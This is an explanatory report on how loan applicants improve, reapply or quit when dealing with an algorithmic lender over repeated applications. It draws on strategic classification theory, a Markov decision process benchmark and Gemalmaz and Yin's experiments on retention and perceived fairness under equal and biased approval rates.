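# How loan applicants respond to an algorithmic lender over repeated applications: improving, continuing and quitting

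## The applicant, the lender and the choices between applications

An algorithmic lender is a bank or other finance company that uses a statistical model to decide, or to help its staff decide, who gets a loan. Much of the research on such lenders examines whether a single decision is accurate and whether it treats groups of applicants alike. But a business that borrows once usually borrows again, and its owner can do a lot between applications.

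A bakery owner applies for a $40,000 loan to replace her ovens, and the lender turns her down. She will need credit again, whether for stock before the holidays or for a van in two years. She can spend money and effort on becoming a better credit risk before she reapplies, reapply with the same file and hope for a different answer, or stop applying.

Her position is an ordinary one. In Federal Reserve Banks' *2026 Report on Employer Firms* (2026), which covers 6,525 US firms with fewer than 500 employees, 86% of firms used some form of financing regularly and 60% had applied for financing in the previous 12 months. Of those applicants, 22% received nothing and another 36% received only part of what they asked for. (The firms were a convenience sample, so the percentages are a rough guide.)

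Researchers call the bakery owner a decision subject, a person about whom an algorithm makes a decision. The favourable decision, the outcome she wants, is loan approval. Her qualification is how well she meets the lender's criteria, and an improvement attempt is a costly effort to raise it, which may fail. Retention is how long applicants keep applying. A study has to define how it measures qualification and retention. In *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models*, Gemalmaz and Yin (2024) had paid volunteers play small-business owners in a simulated series of loan applications. They measured qualification by a person's credit score level and retention by the number of rounds in which the person applied.

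### What the lender computes and what the applicant sees

The lender starts with features, which are recorded facts about an applicant, such as years in business, debts, past repayments and money moving through the bank account. A model fitted to earlier loans combines the features into a score, which represents the chance that the applicant will repay. An approval rule then turns the score into a decision. The simplest rule approves applicants whose scores reach a cut-off.

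The US Small Business Administration (SBA), a federal agency that guarantees bank loans to small firms, used such a cut-off for years. It screened small loans with a commercial business credit score and at one point raised the minimum from 155 to 165. The agency dropped this screen in March 2026 (SBA, *Sunset of SBSS Score for 7(a) Small Loans*, 2026). Lenders may still use their own scoring models for these loans, but if they do, they must record the score and the range they accept. Lenders must also check that the business's operating cash flow is at least 1.10 times its yearly principal and interest payments, including those on the new loan. If the bakery would owe $60,000 a year, it needs $66,000 of operating cash flow. If it has only $62,000, the lender has to move the application to a different loan procedure.

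People often remain involved in lending decisions. According to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026), a trade-press report from October, banks now let AI tools score business borrowers and draft their loan memos before bankers see the request. The term "algorithmic lender" therefore covers a range of lenders, from those that refuse applications fully automatically to those that give a loan officer a score.

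The applicant sees much less of this than the lender does. US law entitles many refused applicants to the reasons, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, explains this requirement in *Comment for 1002.9*, its official commentary on refusal notices. The lender must give the principal reasons, which must be factors it actually scored, but it need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. If a notice lists only "length of residence", she has to guess whether hers was too short. The lender must name a factor even if its link to creditworthiness is unclear, and the CFPB gives the age of the applicant's car as an example. The CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant.

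The bakery owner can learn from a list of that kind what to improve, but not how many points she lacked or how many a smaller overdraft would bring. The decision therefore looks like a matter of chance to her, even if the lender applies a fixed cut-off. That is one reason to describe a lender by its approval rate, the probability that it approves an applicant of a given credit level and group. She can also act on some reasons and not on others. When the Federal Reserve Banks asked firms why lenders had refused them at least some of the credit they sought, 37% named too much existing debt and 30% a low credit score, both of which an owner can work on. But 29% said that lenders do not approve businesses like theirs, which an owner cannot change by keeping better books.

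### Becoming a better borrower or only looking like one

Suppose the owner renegotiates her flour contract and uses the savings to clear a credit card balance. This is real improvement, because she owes less and earns more, so her ability to repay rises along with her score. If she instead leaves the business as it is and declares a higher income on the form, she is gaming, which means changing what the lender measures without becoming a better borrower. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) bases its model of credit lending on the gap between real and declared income. Improving raises both at a high cost to the applicant, while faking raises only the declared figure, at a low cost, and makes the applicant no likelier to repay.

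*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), the paper that gave the field its name, defines gaming as the use of methods that are neither dishonest nor against the rules but bring an unintended advantage. It gives the example of school admissions. Children from homes with many books do better at school, but if a school selected children by the number of books at home, parents would soon buy books and leave them unread in the attic.

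*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) uses cause and effect to distinguish improvement from gaming. An action counts as improvement if it changes both the prediction and the true outcome, here repayment, and as gaming if it changes only the prediction. The same action could be either. Suppose a lender's records show that business owners with tidy monthly accounts default less often. If keeping accounts helps an owner catch trouble early, an owner who starts keeping them becomes a safer borrower. But if careful people simply tend to keep accounts, starting to keep them changes only her file. The lender's records show the same correlation in both cases, so the lender cannot tell from it which kind of response its rule will reward.

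The lender also cannot reward only honest work, because it does not see what applicants do. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) start from this problem in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*. The evaluator sees only applicants' features, and honest work and gaming can change the same feature. The word "gaming" also carries a judgement. Miller and colleagues observe that good and bad here usually mean good and bad for whoever runs the system, and the bakery owner may disagree if the rule was poor to begin with.

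### The one-round model

Strategic classification is the study of decision rules whose subjects change their features in response to the rule. Hardt and colleagues set it up as a game with two moves. The lender, whom they call Jury, publishes a rule. The applicant, whom they call Contestant, sees the rule and decides whether to change her features before the lender applies it. She picks the features that give her the most once she has subtracted the cost of getting there:

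$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_{y}\,\big[f(y) - c(x,y)\big]$$

Here $x$ stands for her present features and $y$ for any features she might move to. $f(y)$ is the decision that the rule gives to $y$, and $c(x,y)$ is the cost of moving from $x$ to $y$. The solution $\Delta(x)$, her best response, is the set of features she ends up with. Hardt and colleagues count approval as $+1$ and refusal as $-1$, so turning a refusal into an approval is worth 2. If staying put costs nothing, an applicant who already passes does not move, and one who fails moves only if she can reach passing features at a cost below 2. She then chooses the passing features with the lowest cost.

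In an example with invented figures, approval is worth $3,000 to any applicant, each extra point of score costs $200, and the cut-off is 165. An owner at 158 needs seven points, so she pays $1,400 and gets her loan. An owner at 145 would have to pay $4,000, which is more than approval is worth, so he doesn't try. Everyone from 151 to 164 pays to reach exactly 165, and the lender approves them too, although it wanted only people who started at 165 or above.

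A lender who foresees this can raise the cut-off to 179. An owner who started at 164 would then need 15 points, which cost as much as the loan is worth to her, so she stays at 164. An owner who started at 165 needs 14 points and pays for them. The lender again approves only the people it wanted, but those who started between 165 and 178 have each had to spend up to $2,800 to prove they were good borrowers all along. Miller and colleagues cite several papers on this kind of social cost, and they trace it to a habit of treating every change of features as gaming. The original game builds in this habit, because Jury aims to classify people correctly by their features before any change. Approving an applicant who had really become a better borrower would therefore still count as a mistake.

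The model assumes that the applicant faces one round, knows the rule and calculates perfectly. Couto and colleagues point to all three assumptions as common in the literature. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026) still describes the idealised best response to a known classifier as the typical way to model applicants. These assumptions are useful because a lender who can predict the response exactly can design a rule around it.

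These assumptions may not fully hold for a bakery owner. She does not know the rule, as her refusal notice shows, although she may learn some of it over time. Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy protects a lender for long, because details leak and outsiders can work out a rule from its decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders. Like Hardt and colleagues, they assume that applicants calculate rationally, and they leave behavioural biases to later work. Some of that work now exists. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) models applicants who are unsure of the classifier and of which features cause which, and refers to other models in which applicants misperceive the rule.

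Performative prediction is a broader theory that starts from the fact that using a predictive model can change the population whose outcomes it predicts, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in *Performative Prediction*. It leaves out the detailed account of the applicant. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) describes strategic classification as one special case of it. The theory adds a way to study where a lender ends up if it keeps refitting its model to data that its own earlier rules helped to shape.

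### What repetition changes

Of the three assumptions, the single round does the most to hide the bakery owner's actual problem.

Improvement lasts from one application to the next. In *Stateful Strategic Regression*, Harris, Heidari and Wu (2021) extend Kleinberg and Raghavan's model to many rounds and let some kinds of effort carry over between rounds. A small business that follows good practice builds up wealth, which it still has at the next application. In their classroom version, a student who learns the material still knows it at the next test, while one who copies answers has to copy again. With more rounds ahead, an evaluator can therefore induce honest effort that no one-round rule could.

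In an invented example, loan approval is worth $3,000 and the owner can raise her chance of it by ten percentage points, either by really improving or by gaming. Either way, she gains $300 per application on average. Improvement costs $1,000 once, while gaming costs $250 for each application. If she applies once, gaming earns her $50 and improvement loses her $700. After four applications, each has earned her a total of $200, and from the fifth onwards improvement is ahead. It is therefore reasonable for an owner who expects to apply once to game the lender, and for one who expects to apply for years to improve.

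The owner can also learn about her chances from a refusal, though less than it may feel like at the time. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the lender approves half of all businesses like hers or only a fifth, and that each decision is independent of the last. One refusal should raise her confidence in the lower figure from 50% to about 62%, and three should raise it to about 80%. If the lender instead applies a fixed cut-off and nothing in her file has changed, a second application will also fail and she will waste the fee. Reapplying makes sense only if something is different, such as the loan officer, the lender's rule or the length of her trading record. She usually cannot tell which of these situations she is in.

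The applicant can also stop applying, which isn't possible in the one-round game because Contestant always gets a decision. Someone who wants credit but no longer applies because she expects a refusal is called a discouraged borrower. If she is wrong, her mistake tends to last because she gets no more decisions to learn from, whereas an owner who keeps applying will eventually find out that she was too pessimistic.

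Theorists have long written about all of this with very little evidence on what applicants do. Hardt and colleagues did test their method on real data about spam reviews on a Brazilian social network, but they specified the spammers' costs themselves and simulated the gaming. Later models of repeated lending needed a rule for when applicants improve, and researchers chose different ones. As Gemalmaz and Yin recount, people in a 2020 model by Liu and colleagues improved whenever the gain outweighed the cost, while in a model by Zhang and colleagues from the same year, the choice depended mainly on whether the last decision had gone their way. A refusal would therefore matter to the bakery owner in the first model only if it changed her odds, while in the second the refusal itself would drive what she does next.

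In experiments published in 2022 and 2024, Gemalmaz and Yin began to measure how applicants respond to an algorithmic lender. They had no firm prediction about how a lender's bias would affect people's willingness to improve. Applicants whom a lender disfavours might become discouraged, or they might work harder because a better score was their only way to catch up.

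## A repeated loan game and the choices that would maximise earnings

How often people apply is a poor measure of discouragement, because someone who stops after a refusal may be discouraged or may have judged correctly that more applications would lose money. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to know which choice would have earned more, and in a real credit market nobody knows the applicant's exact odds. In the game that Gemalmaz and Yin built for their 2024 paper, the odds are fixed and published, so the best choice at every point can be calculated.

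### The rules

Each participant's business owner was a randomly generated persona with five attributes: a group, a credit score level, the length of the owner's credit history, whether the owner rented or owned a home, and the type of business. The approval rate depended only on the group and the credit score level. The groups were "red" and "blue" and did not represent real-world groups. Credit levels were 50 points wide and ran from 300–350 to 800–850, covering the range of most US credit scores, according to the CFPB. Participants started at levels from 300–350 to 700–750. They knew that the bank used an AI model, that it relied mainly on the credit score, and that a score of 650 or more generally counted as high.

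A participant began with 600 coins. Each application cost 50 coins and an approval paid 100, so an approval left her 50 coins better off and a refusal left her 50 worse off. Nobody had to repay a loan, and the game had no defaults. After one compulsory application, she could play up to nine more rounds, and in each she chose one of three actions:

- pay 5 coins for an attempt to raise her credit score by one level, then pay 50 to apply;
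- pay 50 to apply with her present score;
- stop applying, which ended the game for her.

An improvement attempt succeeded 44% of the time, whatever the applicant's level, though a second study in the same paper made the success rate depend on the level. If the attempt worked, the bank used the new score in that same round, and the applicant could not drop to a lower level later. Gemalmaz and Yin did not tell participants the success rate, so participants could only learn about it by trying.

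Participants could not sit out a round or improve without also applying. The bakery owner could spend a year paying down debt before she went back to the bank, but participants with a low score had to pay for an application that would probably be refused each time they tried to raise it. Ten refusals and nine improvement attempts cost 545 of the 600 coins, so no one could run out of money, and anyone who stopped did so by choice.

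Participants earned a bonus of $2 per 500 coins on top of a base payment of $2, so an application cost 20 cents and an improvement attempt cost 2 cents. Ten approvals in a row with no improvement attempts would bring the account to 1,100 coins and the bonus to its maximum of $4.40.

### Approval rates and feedback

Gemalmaz and Yin randomly assigned each participant to one of two lenders. One treated both groups equally, and its approval rate rose by 7 percentage points per level, from 15% at the lowest to 85% at the highest. The other favoured the red group. At every level, its approval rate was 10 points higher than the equal lender's for red applicants and 10 points lower for blue applicants.

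| Credit level | Advantaged group | Equal treatment | Disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800–850 | 95% | 85% | 75% |
| 750–800 | 88% | 78% | 68% |
| 700–750 | 81% | 71% | 61% |
| 650–700 | 74% | 64% | 54% |
| 600–650 | 67% | 57% | 47% |
| 550–600 | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| 500–550 | 53% | 43% | 33% |
| 450–500 | 46% | 36% | 26% |
| 400–450 | 39% | 29% | 19% |
| 350–400 | 32% | 22% | 12% |
| 300–350 | 25% | 15% | 5% |

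The 20-point gap in approval rates between the groups equals the effect of almost three credit levels. If two applicants start at the same level, the disadvantaged one has to climb three levels to pass the advantaged one's starting approval rate. With a 44% chance of success per attempt, this takes about seven attempts on average, out of a maximum of nine.

After each application, the participant learned whether the bank had approved it, but not why. She also saw how the lender had treated between 12,000 and 12,200 other applicants in that round, all simulated with the same approval rates. One set of flowcharts split these applicants into those with and without a high credit score. A second set covered people at her own level and one level above or below. Both sets showed red and blue applicants separately.

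Gemalmaz and Yin chose flowcharts because earlier work by Shen and colleagues had found that people without technical training can follow them. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022) reports that they interviewed 7 people and surveyed 102 to find out what confuses lay readers about the standard table of a model's right and wrong decisions, then designed four alternatives. The flowchart was one of the two that performed best.

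The feedback was also fairly precise. If the simulated applicants were spread evenly over groups and levels, each combination contained about 550 of them, and the observed approval rate would typically differ from the true rate by about two percentage points. A participant who read the charts carefully could therefore estimate her chance of approval well, but she had no similar information about how often attempts to improve succeeded.

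### The game as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is a model of someone who makes a series of choices whose results depend partly on chance. Cleynen, de Saporta and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate it with a doctor who decides at each of 50 visits whether to treat a cancer patient. The loan game has the same parts:

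- The state is the applicant's present situation. Here it consists of her credit level and the number of rounds left. Someone who has quit is in a terminal state, from which there is no return.
- The actions are the three choices above. An applicant at 800–850 has only two, because she cannot rise any further.
- The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state. An improvement attempt moves her up one level with probability 0.44 and leaves her where she is with probability 0.56. Applying without an attempt leaves her level unchanged.
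- The reward is what she gains or loses in the round. If her approval rate is $q$, an application earns $100q - 50$ coins on average. An improvement attempt costs another 5 coins, and quitting earns nothing.
- The horizon is the number of rounds in which she has a choice, here nine.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The payoff-maximising benchmark is the policy of an applicant who knows all the odds and cares only about her expected earnings.

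"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Suppose two applicants are at the same level with the same number of rounds left, but the bank has approved one three times in a row and refused the other three times in a row. Their prospects are identical, so the benchmark choice is the same for both. An applicant who knows the odds has nothing to learn from a refusal. She therefore resembles the people in Liu and colleagues' cost-benefit model, not those in Zhang and colleagues' model, who react to the last decision.

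### Working backwards from the last round

An applicant with a 50% chance of approval breaks even on average. Each additional percentage point raises her expected earnings by one coin per application, so she gains an average of 7 coins at 57% and loses an average of 7 at 43%.

An improvement attempt adds 7 points with probability 0.44, which is 3.08 points on average. She has that gain in the current round and in every later round she plays. If she stays for all $n$ remaining rounds, the current one included, an attempt is worth

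$$3.08\,n - 5$$

coins. In the last round, it loses 1.92 coins. With two rounds left it gains 1.16, and with nine left it gains 22.72. She should therefore try to improve in every round except the last, unless she has already reached the top level. Eight attempts add about 95 coins in total to what she would earn by applying nine times with her original score.

Whether she should stay at all is harder to work out. A low-level applicant loses money on her next few applications but may climb to a level where she earns it back, and if she fails to climb she can still leave. The usual method is to start from the end. Let $V_n(\ell)$ be the most she can expect to earn from $n$ remaining rounds at credit level $\ell$, and let $r_\ell$ be the average reward from an application at that level. With no rounds left, $V_0$ is zero. For every earlier point below the top level,

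$$V_n(\ell)=\max\begin{cases}0\\ r_\ell+V_{n-1}(\ell)\\ -5+0.44\,[r_{\ell+1}+V_{n-1}(\ell+1)]+0.56\,[r_\ell+V_{n-1}(\ell)]\end{cases}$$

The three lines of the game's Bellman equation stand for quitting, applying as she is, and trying to improve before applying. The values for the last round determine those for the second-to-last round, and so on back to the first choice.

The benchmark figures below were calculated for this report from the game's published rules and are not results from Gemalmaz and Yin. The calculation assumes that the applicant knows the approval rates and the success rate, is risk-neutral (she values a gamble at its average payoff), and applies when quitting and applying are worth the same.

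Under equal treatment, an applicant in the last round should apply if she is in the 550–600 band or higher, where her approval rate is at least 50%. With nine rounds left, she should also keep applying at 500–550, because she has time to move up. At 450–500 she should leave right after the compulsory application, even though two successful attempts would bring her to break-even.

That last result depends partly on the rule that applicants must apply every time they try to improve. If the applicant at 450–500 could spend a round on a 5-coin attempt without applying, she would have a 44% chance of reaching 500–550 with eight rounds left, a position worth about 19 coins. The attempt would be worth 8 coins on average and cost 5, so she would stay. In the actual game, she must also pay for an application that is likely to fail.

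### An applicant who starts at 500–550

Suppose an applicant with the equal lender starts at 500–550, where the approval rate is 43%. Her compulsory application loses 7 coins on average. She then chooses what to do next, with nine rounds left.

If she tries to improve, she will probably lose money in the next round too. She pays 5 coins for the attempt. With probability 0.44 she rises to 550–600 and breaks even on the application, and with probability 0.56 she stays put and loses another 7 coins on average. Her average loss for the round is therefore 8.92 coins. She accepts this loss because a successful attempt raises her approval rate for the rest of the game.

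Trying to improve takes several rounds to pay off. If an applicant stays to the end whatever happens, she is on average 17.5 coins down after three of these rounds. The fourth is the first to earn a small profit on average, and her running total turns positive only in the seventh. By the end she has made about 32 coins. If she had applied nine times without ever trying to improve, she would have lost 63.

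She earns slightly more if she is willing to quit. Suppose her first three attempts fail and she is still at 500–550 with six rounds left. Another round still costs 8.92 coins on average, but if the attempt succeeds, she will have five rounds at 550–600 or above, worth 23.1 coins. A 44% chance of that is worth 10.2 coins, so one more try gains her about 1.3. If that fails too, a success in the next round would leave only four rounds, worth 12.7 coins. A 44% chance of that is worth 5.6 coins, less than the round costs, so she should quit.

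She should therefore stay at 500–550 only while six or more rounds remain. If she committed with six rounds left to playing them all regardless of the results, she would lose 5.4 coins on average. The sixth-to-last round is worth playing because she can leave if she fails once more. About one in ten applicants who start at this level fail four times in a row and leave with five rounds unplayed. The others reach 550–600 in time and play to the end.

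With this policy, her nine optional rounds are worth 33.6 coins, only about one coin more than if she never quit. Her earnings depend far more on whether she improves than on exactly when she quits.

### How unequal treatment changes the benchmark

An improvement attempt is worth the same to disadvantaged and advantaged applicants, as long as they stay in the game. Unequal treatment raises or lowers every approval rate by 10 points, but each step of improvement still adds 7 points. The lender's bias therefore gives applicants who stay no financial reason to change how hard they try.

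It does change who should stay. An applicant at 450–500 has a 46% chance of approval in the advantaged group and a 26% chance in the disadvantaged group. The advantaged applicant is one step away from making a profit, while the disadvantaged applicant would need four. The table gives the benchmark for each group, averaged over the nine possible starting levels and including the compulsory application.

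| | Advantaged group | Equal treatment | Disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest level worth staying at with nine rounds left | 400–450 | 500–550 | 550–600 |
| Starting levels at which to quit after one application | 2 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Mean number of applications | 7.5 | 5.9 | 4.7 |
| Mean number of improvement attempts | 5.0 | 3.7 | 2.6 |

Near the border, the best choice depends on the number of rounds left in both groups. An advantaged applicant at 400–450 should make one attempt and leave if it fails. At 450–500, she can stay until only three rounds are left. A disadvantaged applicant at 550–600 should leave after two failures. At 600–650, she should also leave when only three rounds are left. Above these levels, applicants make a profit on average even without improving, so they should never quit.

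Most benchmark applicants apply either once or ten times, and almost none apply close to the average of 5.9 times under equal treatment. That average comes mainly from four starting levels at which applicants leave at once and five at which they nearly always stay. Among real participants, the group averages were much closer together.

In the benchmark, a disadvantaged applicant makes about half as many improvement attempts as an advantaged one (2.6 against 5.0), although each attempt is worth the same to both. The whole difference comes from quitting, because someone who has left the game cannot try to improve. So if disadvantaged participants made fewer attempts in total, this alone would not show that the lender had made them less willing to improve. One would also have to look at how often they tried in the rounds they played.

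Comparing the two lenders' overall averages could completely hide the effect of unequal treatment. With equal numbers in each group, benchmark applicants apply 6.1 times on average to the unequal lender and 5.9 times to the equal lender, and make 3.8 and 3.7 improvement attempts respectively. The averages are close because the unequal lender's advantaged group applies more often and its disadvantaged group less often, and these differences almost cancel out. Even if everyone responded perfectly to the odds, researchers would find it hard to detect a difference between the lenders in an experiment of ordinary size unless they analysed the groups separately.

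### The simulation behind the five-coin price

Gemalmaz and Yin built a Markov decision process to set the price of an improvement attempt. In an appendix, they considered prices of 1, 5, 10 and 20 coins. For each price, they calculated the best policy under equal treatment and for the favoured and disfavoured groups, then simulated 1,000 applicants from each starting level following that policy for up to nine rounds. They chose 5 coins, an intermediate price, so that participants would have to think carefully about whether and when to improve. They reasoned that people might always try to improve if attempts were too cheap and might never try if they were too expensive.

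The formula for the value of an attempt gives a somewhat different picture. For an applicant who stays to the end, has not reached the top and knows the odds, these are the rounds in which an attempt pays:

| Price of an attempt | When it pays | Rounds out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 coin | always | 9 |
| 5 coins | two or more rounds left | 8 |
| 10 coins | four or more rounds left | 6 |
| 20 coins | seven or more rounds left | 3 |

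By this measure, 5 coins is close to the cheap end. An applicant who knows the success rate and plans to stay should try in every round but one. Mainly people who don't know the success rate or are close to quitting need to think carefully about the price.

The two calculations also define the state differently. Gemalmaz and Yin have one state for each credit level and one for having left the game, but don't include the number of rounds left. They solved the model by value iteration, which starts with a guess at the value of every state and improves it by repeatedly applying the Bellman equation. Starting with values of zero and keeping the best choices from each of the first nine passes is the same as working backwards from the last round. Running the method until the choices settle gives a single choice for each credit level.

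Cleynen and colleagues point out that an optimal policy can ignore the date in a game without an end, but that the best action may change over time when the number of rounds is fixed. *Learning in Mean Field Games* (2022) explains that the way to handle this is to add time to the state or solve the problem backwards. The difference matters most for applicants near the border. A policy based on credit level alone cannot specify that an applicant at 500–550 should stay for four failed attempts and then leave.

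The appendix counts 12 credit levels, but the approval table allows only 11. Steps of 50 points from 300–350 to 800–850 give 11 levels, as do steps of 7 percentage points from 15% to 85%. A twelfth level at the top would have an approval rate of 102% in the advantaged group. The benchmark here therefore uses 11 levels. An extra level would mainly affect applicants who start high, because the others rarely reach the top.

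### Applicants who do not know the odds

Participants had less information than the benchmark assumes, since they did not know how often improvement attempts succeed. This hardly affects whether they should try at first. With nine rounds left, an attempt raises expected earnings for anyone who will stay to the end if the success rate is above 8%. With two rounds left, the rate has to be above 36%, but by then most participants would have seen the results of several attempts.

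An applicant's belief about how often attempts succeed matters a great deal for the decision to stay. Someone who starts at 500–550 under equal treatment and plans to play all nine rounds comes out ahead only if more than about a third of attempts succeed. The true rate of 44% is not far above that, and after a few unlucky attempts she could easily believe it is lower.

Cleynen and colleagues describe an extension of the model for such cases, the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. It adds a running count of past results to the state, so that the decision-maker's estimate of the odds changes with experience. Suppose the applicant at 500–550 knows the approval rates from the flowcharts but starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, so she expects half of all attempts to succeed. Her estimate falls to a third after one failure and a quarter after two. With seven rounds left,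 her best choice is then to quit, even accounting for what she could learn from another attempt.

An applicant who knew the true rate would have tried twice more. At the start, 31% of applicants fail twice in a row, but only 10% fail four times in a row. Many people at this level could therefore leave earlier than the benchmark applicant would and still be responding sensibly to what they have seen. Unlike the benchmark applicant, they also have good reason to learn from recent experience, though they should learn from failed improvement attempts rather than refused loans.

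The benchmark also leaves out the value of the applicant's time. Staying is worth 33.6 coins, or 13 cents, to the applicant at 500–550. The median participant in the first study spent 27 minutes on it and earned $4.30, or about $9.60 an hour. At that rate, 13 cents is about 50 seconds' pay. Nine rounds with flowcharts to read would probably take longer, so a participant who cared about her hourly earnings might well leave.

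A wrong choice costs more away from the border. An applicant who starts at 700–750 can expect to make about $1.04 by staying. One who starts at 300–350 and plays to the end loses about 88 cents on average, even if she tries to improve whenever that makes sense. A small miscalculation is therefore a much less plausible explanation for staying all nine rounds at the bottom of the scale, or leaving after one round near the top, than for making the same choices at 500–550.

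## Staying or quitting when applicants cannot improve

In the simplest version of the loan game, an applicant can apply again or leave, but she cannot change her credit score. Gemalmaz and Yin (2022) ran two experiments with this version before they added improvement attempts in *Understanding Decision Subjects’ Fairness Perceptions and Retention in Repeated Interactions*. An applicant with a low score has no good reason to put up with a few losing rounds, as she might if she could improve, so it is easy to say who should leave and when.

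The starting balance, application fee, reward for an approval and limit of ten rounds were the same as in the later game, and in both games participants had to apply in the first round. Each participant was randomly assigned a credit score in one of 12 ranges, from 480–510 to 810–840. Participants knew that a score above 660 was generally considered high and that a higher score gave them a better chance of a loan, but the lender distinguished only between scores below 660 and scores of 660 or more. Every 500 coins were worth $1.50 at the end, so the 50 coins gained from an approval or lost with a refusal were worth 15 cents.

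### Who should have left at once

As in the later game, one lender treated the red and blue groups equally and the other favoured the red group. An application again broke even at an approval rate of 50%.

| Treatment of her group | Credit score | Approval rate | Average result per application | Average result of nine more | Best choice after round one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 660 or more | 70% | +20 coins | +180 coins | Stay |
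| Equal | Below 660 | 30% | −20 | −180 | Quit |
| Advantaged | 660 or more | 90% | +40 | +360 | Stay |
| Advantaged | Below 660 | 40% | −10 | −90 | Quit |
| Disadvantaged | 660 or more | 50% | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Disadvantaged | Below 660 | 20% | −30 | −270 | Quit |

Because the odds never change, the best choice is the same in every round, and a payoff-maximising applicant applies either once or ten times. Half of the score ranges lie below 660, so about half of the participants should have left after the compulsory application, whatever their group. Even advantaged participants with scores below 660 lost money on average, so being advantaged should not change anyone's decision to stay. A disadvantage matters only to people with high scores, who break even instead of making a clear profit.

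Participants had the information to work this out. The flowcharts they saw after each application covered 1,000 to 1,200 simulated applicants. About 275 of these were in a given participant's group and on the same side of the 660 line as her. With that many cases, the displayed approval rate would typically be within about three percentage points of the true rate, so she could hardly mistake a 30% chance for a 50% chance.

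### How long people stayed

In Study 1, 809 US workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, each played with one of the two lenders. Gemalmaz and Yin compared the two groups using regressions that adjusted for each person's attitude to risk, measured in a survey after the game.

Unequal treatment had no detectable effect on the average number of applications (0.12 fewer, standard error 0.26), but this average combines two groups that moved in opposite directions. Compared with people under equal treatment, disadvantaged applicants applied 0.69 fewer times (p = 0.023) and advantaged applicants applied 0.58 more times (p = 0.075). The increase is the weaker finding because it misses the usual 0.05 threshold, and the benchmark doesn't predict it.

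Participants with higher scores stayed only slightly longer, by about 0.19 rounds for each step up the 12 score ranges. Under equal treatment, the number of applications a payoff-maximising applicant makes jumps from one to ten at a score of 660. A straight line fitted through that jump would rise by about 1.13 rounds per range, about six times the participants' slope. If participants' retention also jumped at 660, a slope of 0.19 would mean that those with high scores made about 1.5 more applications on average than those with low scores, compared with nine more for payoff-maximising applicants.

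Most of the shortfall seems to come from people with low scores who stayed too long. Under equal treatment, people stayed for an average of 5.6 to 7.7 rounds, by a rough calculation from the published regression coefficients. With a gap of 1.5 rounds between people with low and high scores, those with low scores would have applied about five to seven times, when they should have applied once. Those with high scores would have stopped about 1.5 to 3.5 rounds short of ten.

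People may have stayed too long partly because it cost them little. Another application cost a low-scoring person under equal treatment 6 cents on average, and some people may have been happy to pay that for another try. People who described themselves as more willing to take risks stayed longer. The benchmark applicant is risk-neutral, so someone who enjoys gambling can stay longer than the benchmark without making a mistake.

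Disadvantage may also have driven away mainly people with high scores, though the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.099). The regression estimate of the drop is zero in the lowest score range and about 1.5 rounds in the highest. This fits the benchmark, because applicants with low scores should leave under either lender.

### Separating one's own odds from the other group's

An advantaged applicant in Study 1 had a better chance than she would have had with the equal lender and a better chance than the blue group, and she might have stayed for either reason. Likewise, a disadvantaged applicant might have left because her own odds were poor or because she resented seeing others do better.

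To separate these explanations, Gemalmaz and Yin recruited 636 new participants for Study 2, put them all in the red group and always gave them a 70% chance with a high score and a 30% chance with a low one. The blue group's odds were the same in one version, lower in another (50% and 20%) and higher in the third (90% and 40%). If comparison with others drives people away, participants in the third version should have quit sooner, but the share of people still applying after each round was almost the same in all three.

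Across the two experiments, participants also applied more times when their own odds of approval were better. For each participant, Gemalmaz and Yin averaged the approval rates that the flowcharts showed for her group and score category in the rounds she played. In a regression on the pooled data, retention rose by 3.74 rounds (standard error 0.48) for each 100-percentage-point increase in this average, so an applicant with a 70% chance applied about 1.5 more times than one with a 30% chance. With this average included in the regression, the estimated effect of being better or worse off than the other group was less than 0.05 rounds. The standard errors were just under 0.3, so the true effect could still be about half a round in either direction.

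This also explains the group differences in Study 1. Being advantaged raised a person's approval rate by 20 percentage points if her score was high and by 10 if it was low, or 15 on average. Being disadvantaged lowered it by the same amounts. At 3.74 rounds per 100 points, a change of 15 points is worth 0.56 rounds, close to the 0.58 and 0.69 that Study 1 found. (The agreement is partly built in, because the pooled data include Study 1.)

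The results suggest that a bakery owner whose own chances stayed the same would keep applying to a lender for about as long even if it approved other kinds of business more often. But the groups in the game were only colours, red and blue, and a lender that favoured one sex or race might provoke people to leave in a way that this lender did not. Players also had no rival lender to go to. If real applicants respond mainly to their own odds, the groups with the worst odds will gradually disappear from the lender's data, a process that theorists have modelled as group departure.

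### What people called fair

Perceived fairness followed a different pattern from retention. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) provide the clearest earlier evidence in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a study of a single decision. They told Mechanical Turk workers that an algorithm would decide whether they received a "Masters" qualification, which gives access to better-paid tasks. Some workers saw a table in which the algorithm's error rates were nearly equal across sex, age and race. Others saw large gaps, such as 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women. The researchers then told each worker at random that they had passed or failed, and asked them to rate the algorithm's fairness.

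Among the 579 workers whose answers Wang and colleagues analysed, failing lowered the rating by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale, more than twice the 0.41-point drop from seeing unequal error rates between groups. The workers did not then choose whether to stay or leave.

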